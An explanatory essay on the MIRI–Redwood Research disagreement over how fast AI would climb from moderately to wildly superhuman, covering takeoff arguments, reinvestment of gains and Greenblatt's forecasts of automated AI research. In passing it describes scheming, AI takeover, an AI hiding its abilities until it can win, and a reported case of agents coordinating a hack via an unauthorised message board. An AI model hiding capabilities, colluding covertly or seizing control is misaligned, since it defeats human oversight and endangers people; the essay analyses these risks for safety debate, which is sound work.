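# Could a moderately superhuman AI quickly build an overwhelmingly superhuman one? The disagreement between MIRI and Redwood Research

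## The question and what each organisation claims

AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. Suppose one company's AIs become slightly better than its best human researchers. The company runs many copies of them day and night to develop better AI, and adds few new chips over the next twelve months. At the end of that year, it might have a somewhat better research assistant, or it might have a system that no person, company or government could compete with or control.

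Introducing the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode in August 2026, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote that if automated research started from AI that already matched people and made about six years' worth of progress in one year, the result would be "definitively and wildly superhuman". Six years is roughly the gap between GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and Mythos, a leading 2026 model by the company Anthropic. Greenblatt's median guess was slightly lower, at four or five years of progress in that year.

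The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research both think that AI could progress from expert level to something far beyond it, and that this would be very dangerous. They disagree about how quick and smooth this progress would be, and about whether the time in between would give anyone a real chance to make the outcome safe.

### Terms

People use the word "superintelligence" for different levels of ability, which causes some of the confusion. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introductory essay on the danger of extinction from AI, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood uses the term for systems that are qualitatively "much smarter than top human experts". In the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), he remarked that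 MIRI seems to define the term in a way that could include weaker systems. The difference matters here because the disagreement is about whether the weaker systems could quickly build the stronger ones.

A *moderately superhuman* AI is somewhat better than top human experts at AI research and most other intellectual work. A *wildly superhuman* AI is so far beyond the best humans and human institutions that they could not compete with it or check it. MIRI suggests picturing it as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, though slow physical experiments would keep their technology from advancing quite that fast.

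Real systems will not fit neatly into either level. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* raises the possibility that an AI that beats experts in some kind of contest may win because it is massively superhuman in some respects, while remaining an idiot in others. "Slightly better than the best researchers" is therefore a rough average over very uneven skills, and two sensible observers could disagree about when an AI reached it.

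*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to wildly superhuman ability. A *capability jump* is a move from moderately to wildly superhuman AI that takes little time or few intermediate steps. *Full automation of AI research* is the point at which AIs can do all the work of developing better AI. This is a narrower achievement than outdoing people at every job. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel's test for the broader achievement was whether an AI could arrive in Texas politics in the 1940s and outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. Greenblatt treated that as a separate milestone that would come after full automation of AI research, probably less than a year later.

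*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, and to keep pursuing them when it has the power to do otherwise. If alignment fails, people in this debate fear a *takeover*, in which AIs seize control of the world from humans.

### Possible, soon, and in one step

The phrase "intelligence explosion" tends to combine three claims: that wildly superhuman AI is possible, that it would follow soon after AI at the level of human experts, and that it would arrive in one step, with little in between. A person can accept any of these and doubt the others.

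MIRI and Redwood do not disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. MIRI argues that human brains are nowhere near the limit of what a thinking system can do, partly because of accidents such as the width of the birth canal. A critic commenting under the essay "totally" agreed that many people wrongly think superintelligence is impossible and so underestimate the risk.

Speed is more contested, but the strongest opposition comes from outside both organisations. Patel had long expected shortages of computing power and human expert data to hold progress back. After his debate with Greenblatt, he thought several years of progress in one year was plausible. Others still expect progress to stall. They may accept that AI can exceed human ability but think the next advances will come slowly.

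The speed of progress also doesn't determine whether it is gradual or comes in jumps. If AI made five years of progress in one year, it could still pass through every intermediate level, with each stage lasting a fifth as long, so a model that would have led the field for ten months would lead it for two. AI might also stay close to the level of human experts for a decade and then leap. Safety depends on how long the intermediate systems are around and how much useful work they do in that time. Even in a short stage, a great many AIs running in parallel might do a lot of work. Most of the argument between MIRI and Redwood is about this intermediate stage.

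### Who they are and what they hold

MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. It has studied the alignment of superhuman AI for about two decades. Yudkowsky speaks for its side of this dispute, along with Nate Soares, its president, and Max Harms, a researcher there. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers published in September 2025.

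MIRI thinks AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to ASI, much as game-playing programs spent little time at the level of top professionals before surpassing them. It argues that a system built with anything like present methods would have aims nobody intended, and it expects human extinction as the outcome. Its research leadership would put the chance "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive response in the near term. MIRI therefore demands a worldwide halt. Soares does not think a middle period would prevent this outcome, because developers must at some point succeed on a first critical try, the first occasion on which an AI could take over if it wanted to.

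Redwood Research is a younger non-profit, also in Berkeley. According to his Redwood biography, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, previously worked at MIRI, so the disagreement is in part between former colleagues. Greenblatt is its chief scientist. Redwood is best known for its work on "AI control", which means methods for safely getting useful work out of an AI even if it is working against its developers. In August 2026, Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of a real case of AI working against its developers. According to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, agents built by OpenAI had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

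Redwood's position is harder to reduce to a slogan. Shlegeris's favourite summary, which he gave in the discussion under Raemon's post, is that much will have changed by the time anyone can build ASI, and that it is "definitely not obvious" the changes will be enough, but that they substantially reduce the risk of takeover. He and Greenblatt mainly have in mind the presence of AIs that are very capable without being overwhelming. Greenblatt hopes developers can align AIs that are just good enough to do safety research better than people, and then carry out a *handoff*, giving those AIs the main responsibility for aligning their successors. He cautioned that "doable doesn't mean easy or going to happen by default."

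Redwood does not deny the climb to overwhelmingly superhuman AI, and its staff are not optimists by ordinary standards. In the discussion under MIRI's essay, one critic wrote that his bottom line was not so different from MIRI's, since he thought AI takeover "like 35% likely". The critic was almost certainly Shlegeris, because replies called him Buck when he pressed the same argument further down. This is his personal estimate, which Redwood has not adopted as an institution. Another participant in the same discussion also gave a figure of "maybe 35%", but for a good outcome in which AIs do not start *scheming* (pretending to share their developers' aims while working towards others) until some time after they have outdone top experts, people get a decent stretch of time with them, and the handoff goes well.

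MIRI's 90% and the critic's 35% are estimates of different events, so the difference between them doesn't measure the size of the disagreement. MIRI's figure is for extinction if governments do not step in, while the critic's is for takeover. In a comment under Raemon's post, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill everyone only about 30% of the time, though he expected it to kill most people on average. Soares said that he counts more outcomes as "death" than Greenblatt does, including a future in which AIs keep creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves. A real gap remains after accounting for these differences, and the critic appears to attribute much of it to the middle period. According to a reply in the same line of argument, a three-year window with near-human AIs makes takeover look three times less likely.

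### How the debate got here

The idea of runaway AI improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, and is consistent with an explosion that takes a weekend or half a century. It also starts with a machine already far above us, which is roughly where the present question ends, so it doesn't show whether a machine only slightly above us could set off the same process.

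In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how fast AI would improve and whether the growth would be concentrated in one project or spread across the economy. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve its own AI so fast that it went from obscurity to overwhelming power in weeks or less. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate pieces of know-how, which firms would copy and trade, so that the whole economy would grow faster and no one project would get far ahead of the rest.

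Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the slower view a measurable definition in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (This is slow only in relative terms, since the world economy has never doubled in four years.) Christiano expected AI that was "merely very powerful" to come years before AI that was incredibly powerful. He wrote that the real disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI exists, and that a slow takeoff meant AI would affect the world sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous. He pointed out that people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today, and "earlier" only in relation to superintelligence.

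Yudkowsky wrote those comments in a live chat on 14 September 2021, and then debated the question with Christiano. In another comment that month, he said that the level at which an AI would boost itself to strong superintelligence should not be far above human level and might be below it, which is close to the claim at issue now. The writer Scott Alexander explained the stakes for a wider audience in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that if AI progress is gradual, people will see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate, and they can test AIs slightly below human level and win governments' support.

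The dispute took its present form on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field argues in public. MIRI published *The Problem* on its own website in February 2025 and posted it to LessWrong on 5 August. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Greenblatt objected to a single claim, that AI "vastly outstrips" any human at a task once it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. He asked for a citation. A defender of the essay conceded that the wording was hyperbolic and proposed a milder version, in which human professionals usually stop being competitive "within just a handful of years".

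The essay's critics thought the milder version weakened its case. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the wildly superhuman ones will arrive in a world quite unlike today's. Researchers in that world could study the earlier AIs for signs of misalignment, keep them under control and set them to work on the problem. Shlegeris added that, in honesty, a writer should mention two such years even if sure they would not be enough, because many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI over whether those two years make the situation okay. One contributor to the essay answered that newcomers do not raise takeoff speed among their main objections. The same contributor was "70 percent confident" that most of the essay's points also hold if takeoff is slow, which leaves a fair amount of doubt given how firmly the essay states its conclusion.

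The argument resumed on 20 September 2025, after the book came out, when Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, published a defence of its title. He read the title as a fairly narrow claim that everyone dies if someone builds ASI with anything like current techniques and current understanding. Greenblatt replied that it was clearly meant more broadly, as a claim that everyone dies on the present course unless there is a miracle or a pause of perhaps fifteen years or more. He thought the narrow claim could be true and still miss what is likely to happen. He expected that, by default, developers would have had an enormous amount of work from lesser AIs before anyone built superintelligence, and that neither their techniques nor their understanding need look much like today's by then. Soares doubted that people could "stack lots of dumb labor into an alignment solution", or that they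 could tell when such work was on the right track. He was also dismayed that readers who gave these plans only a decent chance of working were not using the occasion to say that the world should stop.

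## MIRI's case that the climb would be short

MIRI's writers usually combine arguments that AI will eventually far surpass people with arguments that it will do so soon after catching up with them. Redwood already accepts the first claim, so only the arguments for the second bear on the dispute.

### Room above human ability

MIRI has reasons besides the width of the birth canal for thinking human intelligence is far from any natural limit. Humans are a young species whose brains did not evolve for science, and MIRI points out that we are bad at even its basic skills, such as mental arithmetic. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long technical report for MIRI, added that a neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons work at once. He found it incredible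 that such brains could invent new computer science at all, and saw no reason to think they were close to the best design for doing so.

Yudkowsky has argued against the idea that a human-level mind can understand anything that can be understood. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a theorem guarantees this, so the story has no superintelligences. The idea has some appeal because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replied that a person who doesn't understand linear algebra could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. He conceded that every future technology we can now imagine seems to be within reach of human-level abstraction. This is weak evidence that nothing lies beyond human understanding, since nobody can list the technologies that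 people can't imagine.

The room above human ability suggests that AI could eventually far surpass people, but not that it would do so soon. On timing, Yudkowsky argued more modestly that nobody knows of a reason why improving a mind should become sharply harder just above the human level. If it doesn't, the rate of progress that brought AI up to the best humans should carry it past them. AI would then not stall at human level for long, but the climb to overwhelmingly superhuman AI could still take twenty years.

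### The advantages of digital minds

MIRI then lists advantages computers have over brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Computers can have far more working memory, and engineers can redesign a system already in use. They can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

Yudkowsky ranked these advantages in his long argument with Hanson. Hanson pictured an economy of copied human minds running on computers, which might double in size every month or so. Yudkowsky expected extra copies to help least, larger or faster minds to help more, and better-designed minds to help most, since no number of chimpanzees could equal one human researcher. Speed matters because many discoveries have to come one after another. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, their conversation would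 contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential operations in a day, although Yudkowsky admitted that each operation is very simple.

He also thought that humanity was weaker competition for an AI than it looks. Most people are not scientists, most scientists are not working on any given problem, and those who do work on it duplicate one another's efforts and share their ideas slowly, through speech. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the effort humanity actually puts into a problem.

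These advantages do bear on "soon", because a company whose AI matches a top researcher could run many such researchers at once, without waiting decades for people to grow up and train. But it would need chips to spare. Yudkowsky considered the objection that the first advanced AI might already use a large share of the world's computing power, which would make it hard to speed up. He expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms, but couldn't rule this possibility out. By 2025, leading companies were using tens of thousands of top-end chips to train a single system, as Clara Collier noted in a book review quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Yudkowsky answered the objection by arguing that an AI that uses hardware wastefully has more to gain from better algorithms. This may be right, but a quick climb would then depend on how fast the algorithms improve.

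### From chimpanzees to humans

Human evolution is MIRI's main historical evidence that a modest change in design can bring a huge change in ability. Human brains are around four times as large as chimpanzee brains, by Yudkowsky's figure, but have much the same overall anatomy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology and less than 10% of our impact on the world. He meant these percentages as rough illustrations.

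The comparison relies on how slowly natural selection works. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of half a million, and takes about 875 generations if it does. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees, too few for selection to build a new kind of brain from scratch. Selection favoured people who were better at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also design nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concluded that some small changes to a mind bring competence in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

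Yudkowsky also argued that the gains had not begun to run out by the time modern humans appeared. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. If intelligence had been getting ten times harder to improve at each stage, the second step should have taken far longer. He acknowledged that he chose these markers loosely. His argument from brain size is better. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the species would keep the saving and end up with smaller brains. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, and ours now use about a fifth of the body's energy, so the benefit of extra thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it used. Yudkowsky said this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

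Christiano had anticipated the comparison between chimpanzees and humans in *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that it is unsurprising that chimpanzees are nearly useless to an economy, since natural selection did not select them for usefulness. In his view, whatever a process optimises for tends to improve smoothly, while everything else may change abruptly. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so he expected it to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that selection had not aimed at general intelligence in humans either, and had still produced it. He agreed that the curve of progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he thought Christiano had set aside the one known example in favour of an assumption that progress is smooth by default.

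Yudkowsky also conceded in the same reply that machine learning had found another route to some abilities, by absorbing enormous numbers of shallow patterns, and that this route might be somewhat more gradual. His example was GPT-3, and today's leading models come from the same line of work. Evolution is therefore weaker evidence about the AI that companies are building now than about the kind he had in mind in 2013.

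In a debate with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said he had found the comparison fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He thought culture explained part of the human leap, because knowledge accumulated over generations once our ancestors could pass on what they had learned. AIs would not get the same sudden boost, he argued, since developers train them on human knowledge from the start. He added that early humans would also have developed more gradually if they could have learned from another intelligent species.

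Yudkowsky had discussed a similar objection in 2013. He accepted that culture had been a great threshold but doubted that humans were far past it. He argued that thousands of Einsteins who could copy skills directly into each other's heads would build on one another's work far better than we do. But he also raised the counterargument that the first crude ability to share knowledge may have brought most of the benefit, with perfect sharing adding comparatively little. He stressed to Ngo that developers can enlarge AIs and join them together in ways that are impossible with brains, and he expected the history of AI to contain odd thresholds of its own. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a trained neural network's performance by giving it more computing power as it ran. Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on this point, because "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 give better answers when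 they compute for longer.

The evolutionary record is a fair reason to expect some jumps in AI ability, but it doesn't show that one lies between moderately and wildly superhuman AI. The evolutionary changes also took millions of years, which is fast only by evolution's standards. MIRI's case for a climb of months or years therefore depends on the AI continuing to get better at improving AI.

### Reinvesting the gains

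Yudkowsky's 2013 report is about the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its last improvement to do AI research. Once an AI can do this research, its developers can use each gain to help build the next system. By contrast, the appearance of *Homo erectus* did not make natural selection any better at producing *Homo sapiens*.

He illustrated the question with *k*, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In the AI version, an improvement of size 1 leads to another of size *k*, which leads to one of size *k*², and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5, the AI's total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. If *k* stays above 1, the total grows without limit.

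Growth can be slow even when *k* is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the reaction had reached the same *k* without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, for AI to run away quickly, each round of improvement must lead to a larger one, and the rounds must be short.

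Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a *fizzle*, *k* is below 1, perhaps because each equal step in ability takes exponentially more effort than the last, and millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one would. In *combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take on more of the work. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an *explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because the AI rewrites its own software or acquires existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. Short rounds matter because gains compound. An investment that returns 0.1% every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one with a hundredfold annual return.

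Yudkowsky's case for the explosion combines reinvestment with the evolutionary record. Under fairly steady pressure from natural selection, intelligence seems to have risen at a fairly steady rate, or d*I*/d*t* = *c*. If the AI's own intelligence drives the improvement instead, the rate rises with intelligence, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and growth becomes exponential. (Yudkowsky made the argument in words; this is its simplest mathematical form.) But if each step also gets harder as intelligence rises, the extra intelligence may only offset the extra difficulty. Researchers have since tried to measure that balance from records of software progress.

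Yudkowsky expected few AIs to make slow, steady progress on their own. He thought a self-improving AI would either get stuck or start growing rapidly, and that the range in between need not be wide. This is his most direct reason for expecting only a short time with moderately superhuman systems. But it applies to an AI working without outside help, and an AI company would have people and many other AIs working on the problem. Ngo told him in 2021 that humans would keep doing whatever AIs could not yet do, which should make progress past the thresholds more gradual. Yudkowsky said something like this was part of his model and one reason he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human industry altogether.

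He gave no firm estimate of how long the climb would take, writing in 2013 that the period before superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". He added that if one AI took centuries, some faster project would overtake it. He presented the report as an open problem and asked each side to write down its assumed returns precisely enough that past observations could prove them wrong.

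### How capable the first system must be

Yudkowsky thought the argument required a far less capable starting point than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection can't write a computer science paper, yet it produced human minds, though this took something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by one estimate. Human engineers have far more insight but can test far fewer designs. An AI in between, less insightful than a good computer scientist but able to test many more ideas, might be enough to start the climb. Yudkowsky was unsure of this, because a mouse would hardly do better than chance at improving mice, and AIs too might contribute little until they can do real computer science.

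As an upper limit for the threshold, he imagined an AI equivalent of von Neumann, running very fast and exploring many ideas in parallel. If this AI couldn't build something better than itself, he reasoned, neither could people. He guessed that the true threshold was significantly lower. His imagined AI is roughly a moderately superhuman one, so this premise comes closest to the question that divides MIRI and Redwood. It gives good reason to think such an AI could improve on itself, but weaker reason to think it would do so quickly, because human researchers have taken years to make their own improvements, even with a growing supply of chips.

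In an exchange that Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published in 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, suggested that scaling up a machine-learning experiment could also cause a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky treated this as a separate claim from self-improvement. Developers might find that ability rises steeply as they train a system for longer or run more of it in parallel, which he called a "slide". The "edge" was the point at which a system could improve itself all the way to superintelligence, and the "fall" was that self-improvement. He was confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level would be over the edge, and less sure about anything lower. He could not tell from his model how fast a slide would go, or whether it would carry an AI over the edge.

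A sudden gain from scaling could therefore happen even if AIs turned out to be poor at improving AI. The two routes could also reinforce each other. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that adding a lot of hardware might push *k* from below 1 to above it, much as adding uranium bricks did in Chicago. In his reply to Christiano, he imagined a company whose excited staff give their AI ten times the computing power after it turns out to be good at rebuilding itself. He insisted that this was only one possibility and that his view did not depend on it.

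He also said that a von Neumann who could edit his own source code might hesitate for fear of damaging his own goals, which might slow self-improvement. Tallinn pointed out that an AI trying to improve itself would have its own version of the alignment problem.

### How much MIRI relies on speed

MIRI's *The Problem* gives no figure for how "quickly" human-level generality would lead to superintelligence. After discussing the advantages of digital minds, it concludes that AI is much less likely to "get stuck for a long period of time" around the level of the best scientists. Someone who expects two years with moderately superhuman AI could agree, since two years isn't a long plateau.

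Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded far more extreme. He told Christiano that he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within three seconds. The three seconds refer to the attack, not the climb before it. He told Tallinn that an AI that wanted to be sure of winning would hide its abilities and wait until its chances could hardly improve, so people could see nothing unusual even if its abilities had grown over a long period. He has also lengthened one part of his timetable. In his debate with Ngo, he said that the range between a village idiot and Einstein now seemed "a little broader" to him than it once had, partly because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

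*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts less emphasis on speed. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 1*, the first chapter is about whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, which bears mainly on whether the climb could happen eventually. In her review, Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares give the intelligence explosion two sentences in the introduction and never defend it, although everything that follows depends on it. The reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, is evidently by Max Harms of MIRI, since its author refers to Harms's novel *Crystal Society* as his own. Harms wrote that he and Yudkowsky both think an explosion through self-improvement is "at least somewhat likely", but he denied that the book's argument depends on one. The AIs in the book's fictional scenario can't improve themselves much, and become vastly superintelligent only well after they have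 taken control from humans. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares chose this to show that catastrophe doesn't require a fast climb.

Harms made the same point under his own name in a reply to another reviewer, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom he praised for recognising that takeoff speed is "not load-bearing" for the book's main argument. He still considers a short climb fairly likely, and he was explaining the book as he understood it, not speaking for MIRI, so his reply does not show that MIRI has stopped believing in one. Opinions also vary somewhat about what a fast climb would look like. Harms believes Yudkowsky's default guess is that a single AI would seize everything, but he sees no reason why several could not take off together. He also quotes a passage from the book's online resources that calls it "a hard call" whether one AI would come to dominate.

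If MIRI's main argument doesn't depend on a fast climb, MIRI has to show that a slower one would also end badly. A Lawfare reviewer listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Harms agrees that a long, slow period with AIs that are not yet extremely dangerous would help, and that researchers would probably get better at alignment by studying them. He still thinks developers would face a first critical try.

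## Redwood's case that the climb would be fast but pass through a usable period

Greenblatt forecasts four or five years' worth of AI progress in a single year. Yudkowsky argued from evolution and the general idea of reinvested gains, whereas Greenblatt starts from how companies train AI today. He estimates how much research AIs could do with a nearly fixed stock of chips, and how much progress that would produce in twelve months. He often says his numbers are guesses, but they are specific enough to check against one another.

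### How AIs would come to do the research

Greenblatt expects the loop of AIs improving AI to begin when AIs roughly match the best human experts at AI research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt argued that AIs are likely to be especially good at this work because companies are trying very hard to make them good at it and much of it is easy to check. For example, a developer can ask a model to train a small neural network on eight chips, measure the network's performance, and reinforce whatever the model did to raise the score. The developer can then write many similar exercises, covering image classifiers, video generators or programs that learn to play games.

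Greenblatt thought AI research was in some ways easier to practise than mathematics, where AIs have recently advanced very quickly. Someone trying to train a network twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while someone working on a proof often can't tell how close they are. Separate improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other. He considered machine learning a shallow field, and pointed out that anyone can quickly explain scaling laws, one of its most important ideas. These laws relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. Patel suggested that the easy discoveries might be used up by 2030. Greenblatt allowed that this could be right, but expected the remaining work to need good judgement about experiments more than deep insight.

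The hardest part to practise is deciding what to include in the largest experiments, because a company gets only a few attempts at them. Greenblatt mentioned GPT-4.5, a big model that people at OpenAI reportedly found disappointing. AIs could partly get around the shortage of attempts by working at smaller scale, as companies already do. The leading models' price per token (roughly a word fragment) has not risen much since 2023, despite enormous investment. Greenblatt thinks this is partly because companies have kept their models smaller so that they can train them more often and learn faster.

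He expected the transfer of skill from small exercises to real research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". His main evidence is that AIs have improved at almost every mental task he can think of, including those that are hard to check. This shows that some skill carries over, but the forecast requires enough to carry over for AIs to replace the world's best researchers at the judgements those researchers find hardest.

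### What would hold the pace down

Each further gain in AI research tends to take more work than the last. Companies have kept progress fairly steady by adding chips and researchers every year. In the year after full automation, they could add a huge number of automated researchers but comparatively few chips.

The AI researchers would need those chips both to think and to run experiments. Greenblatt guessed at the split in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He thought OpenAI was using about a quarter of its computing power for customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. An automated company might use a fifth to run its AI researchers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, which would leave almost nothing for customers. On these figures, computing power for experiments would grow by only a fifth, while research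 labour would grow enormously.

More labour would therefore help only if researchers could learn much more from each experiment, which Greenblatt thinks is possible. Human researchers lose a lot of time to bugs and badly chosen settings, and a company with plenty of chips can make up for such mistakes by running more experiments. His example is the method behind reasoning models, in which developers reward a model for working through a problem in steps and reaching the right answer. He suspects this method would have given interesting results in mathematics even on GPT-3, if someone had scaled it up and got the details right.

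He also gave about a one-in-four chance that automating AI research would hardly speed up progress. According to the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, his 25th-percentile case is that progress after full automation would be "just barely faster" than before, most likely because brilliant AI researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

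### When it might happen

Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated if a company could remove all but five or ten of the people working on it and, after a short adjustment, lose less than 5% of its speed. In a February 2025 interview, he gave a 25% chance that AI capable of roughly automating an AI company would exist within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which put his median in early 2033. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which is only slightly above the 25% he had given in the interview for a similar date. By August 2026 his median was around 2030 or 2031.

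Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is earlier than these dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that events would clearly falsify that prediction by the middle of 2027, and that AI would by then make research engineering perhaps twice as fast. Full automation could also come much later than 2031. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of the capacity of chip factories, which leaves room for fewer than three doublings before further growth depends on building new factories. It forecast that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after the growth in computing power did.

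In August 2026 Greenblatt also gave a median of around 2033 for AI that is better than people at every job. This looks odd given his view that such AI would probably arrive within a year of full automation. He said only that the gap between his median dates for the two milestones was longer than his median estimate of the time between them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose full automation is equally likely in each of the nine years from 2027 to 2035, so its median date is 2031. AI that beats people at every job then has an 80% chance of following one year later and a 20% chance of following ten years later. It arrives by 2032 only if full automation comes by 2031 and the gap is short, which has a probability of 5/9 × 0.8, or 44%. For 2033 the probability is 6/9 × 0.8, or 53%, so the median date is 2033. That is two years after the median for full automation, even though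 the typical gap is one year, because the minority of slow cases pushes the median back. Greenblatt's case in which automation barely speeds anything up would have this effect.

The one-year figure is therefore the better one to use when planning for the period after full automation. The gap between 2031 and 2033 does not mean that Greenblatt expects two years to pass between the full automation of research and AI surpassing people at everything else.

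### From GPT-3 to Mythos

Greenblatt's figure of five years of progress includes gains from both better algorithms and more computing power, because AI improves through both in a normal year. Researchers combine the two in a measure called *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. For example, if a new way of filtering training data lets a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has gone up tenfold without any new chips.

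The step from GPT-3 to Mythos shows how much software improvements would have to achieve. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train, and Greenblatt estimated that Mythos took more than a thousand times as many. If AIs had fully automated AI research when GPT-3 was new, then to make five or six years of progress in one year, they would have had to build something like Mythos with the chips of that time. They would have needed to make all the algorithmic discoveries that people made in the years between, and then find further improvements worth another factor of a thousand to make up for having less computing power.

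To estimate how much research this is, Greenblatt asked how good a model a company could train today with only the computing power used to train GPT-3. He estimated it would be moderately better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. So with computing power held fixed, a little over six years of better algorithms and data produced as much progress as the industry as a whole made in the first three or four of those years. He concluded that five years of overall progress would take very roughly eight years of algorithmic progress.

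Published measurements suggest that this is about right, or slightly low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. A thousandfold rise in computing power over six years is also slightly more than threefold a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they and computing power each contributed about half of the progress, so matching five years of overall progress through algorithms alone would take about ten years of algorithmic progress. At fourfold a year, it would take about nine.

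The underlying rate is much less certain than these calculations suggest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability will fall perhaps twentyfold in the next year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. Better algorithms would make up a factor of a thousand in under two and a half years at twentyfold a year, but would take ten years at twofold. These figures also measure how quickly developers catch up with a level of ability that already exists. That may be easier than getting there first, because latecomers can copy the leaders, while AIs building the world's most advanced system would have nobody to copy.

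The comparison has other weaknesses. Greenblatt said GPT-3 might be a little too old to be a good starting point. Patel argued that much of the progress since then came from data that companies bought from human experts, which AIs could not simply think up. The comparison also measures how much research would get done in the year, but not how much that research would improve an AI already better than the best people.

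### Whether his 2025 and 2026 figures agree

In the February 2025 interview, Greenblatt's median guess was that progress would be about 20 times faster at the point of full automation, with a range of 10 to 50, and that the first year would bring five to six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Software improvements of that size would be equivalent to having 100,000 to a million times as much computing power.

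The speed-up came from an AI workforce that he pictured as 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times faster than a person. He got the 50 by multiplying four advantages: AIs would think about five times as fast as people, work around the clock (a factor of three), coordinate better (a factor of two), and switch between larger and smaller models as a task required (another factor of two). The product is 60, but he explained in June 2025 that he had rounded it down, partly for fear of overestimating. Progress would speed up by less than 50 times because the experiments would still need chips.

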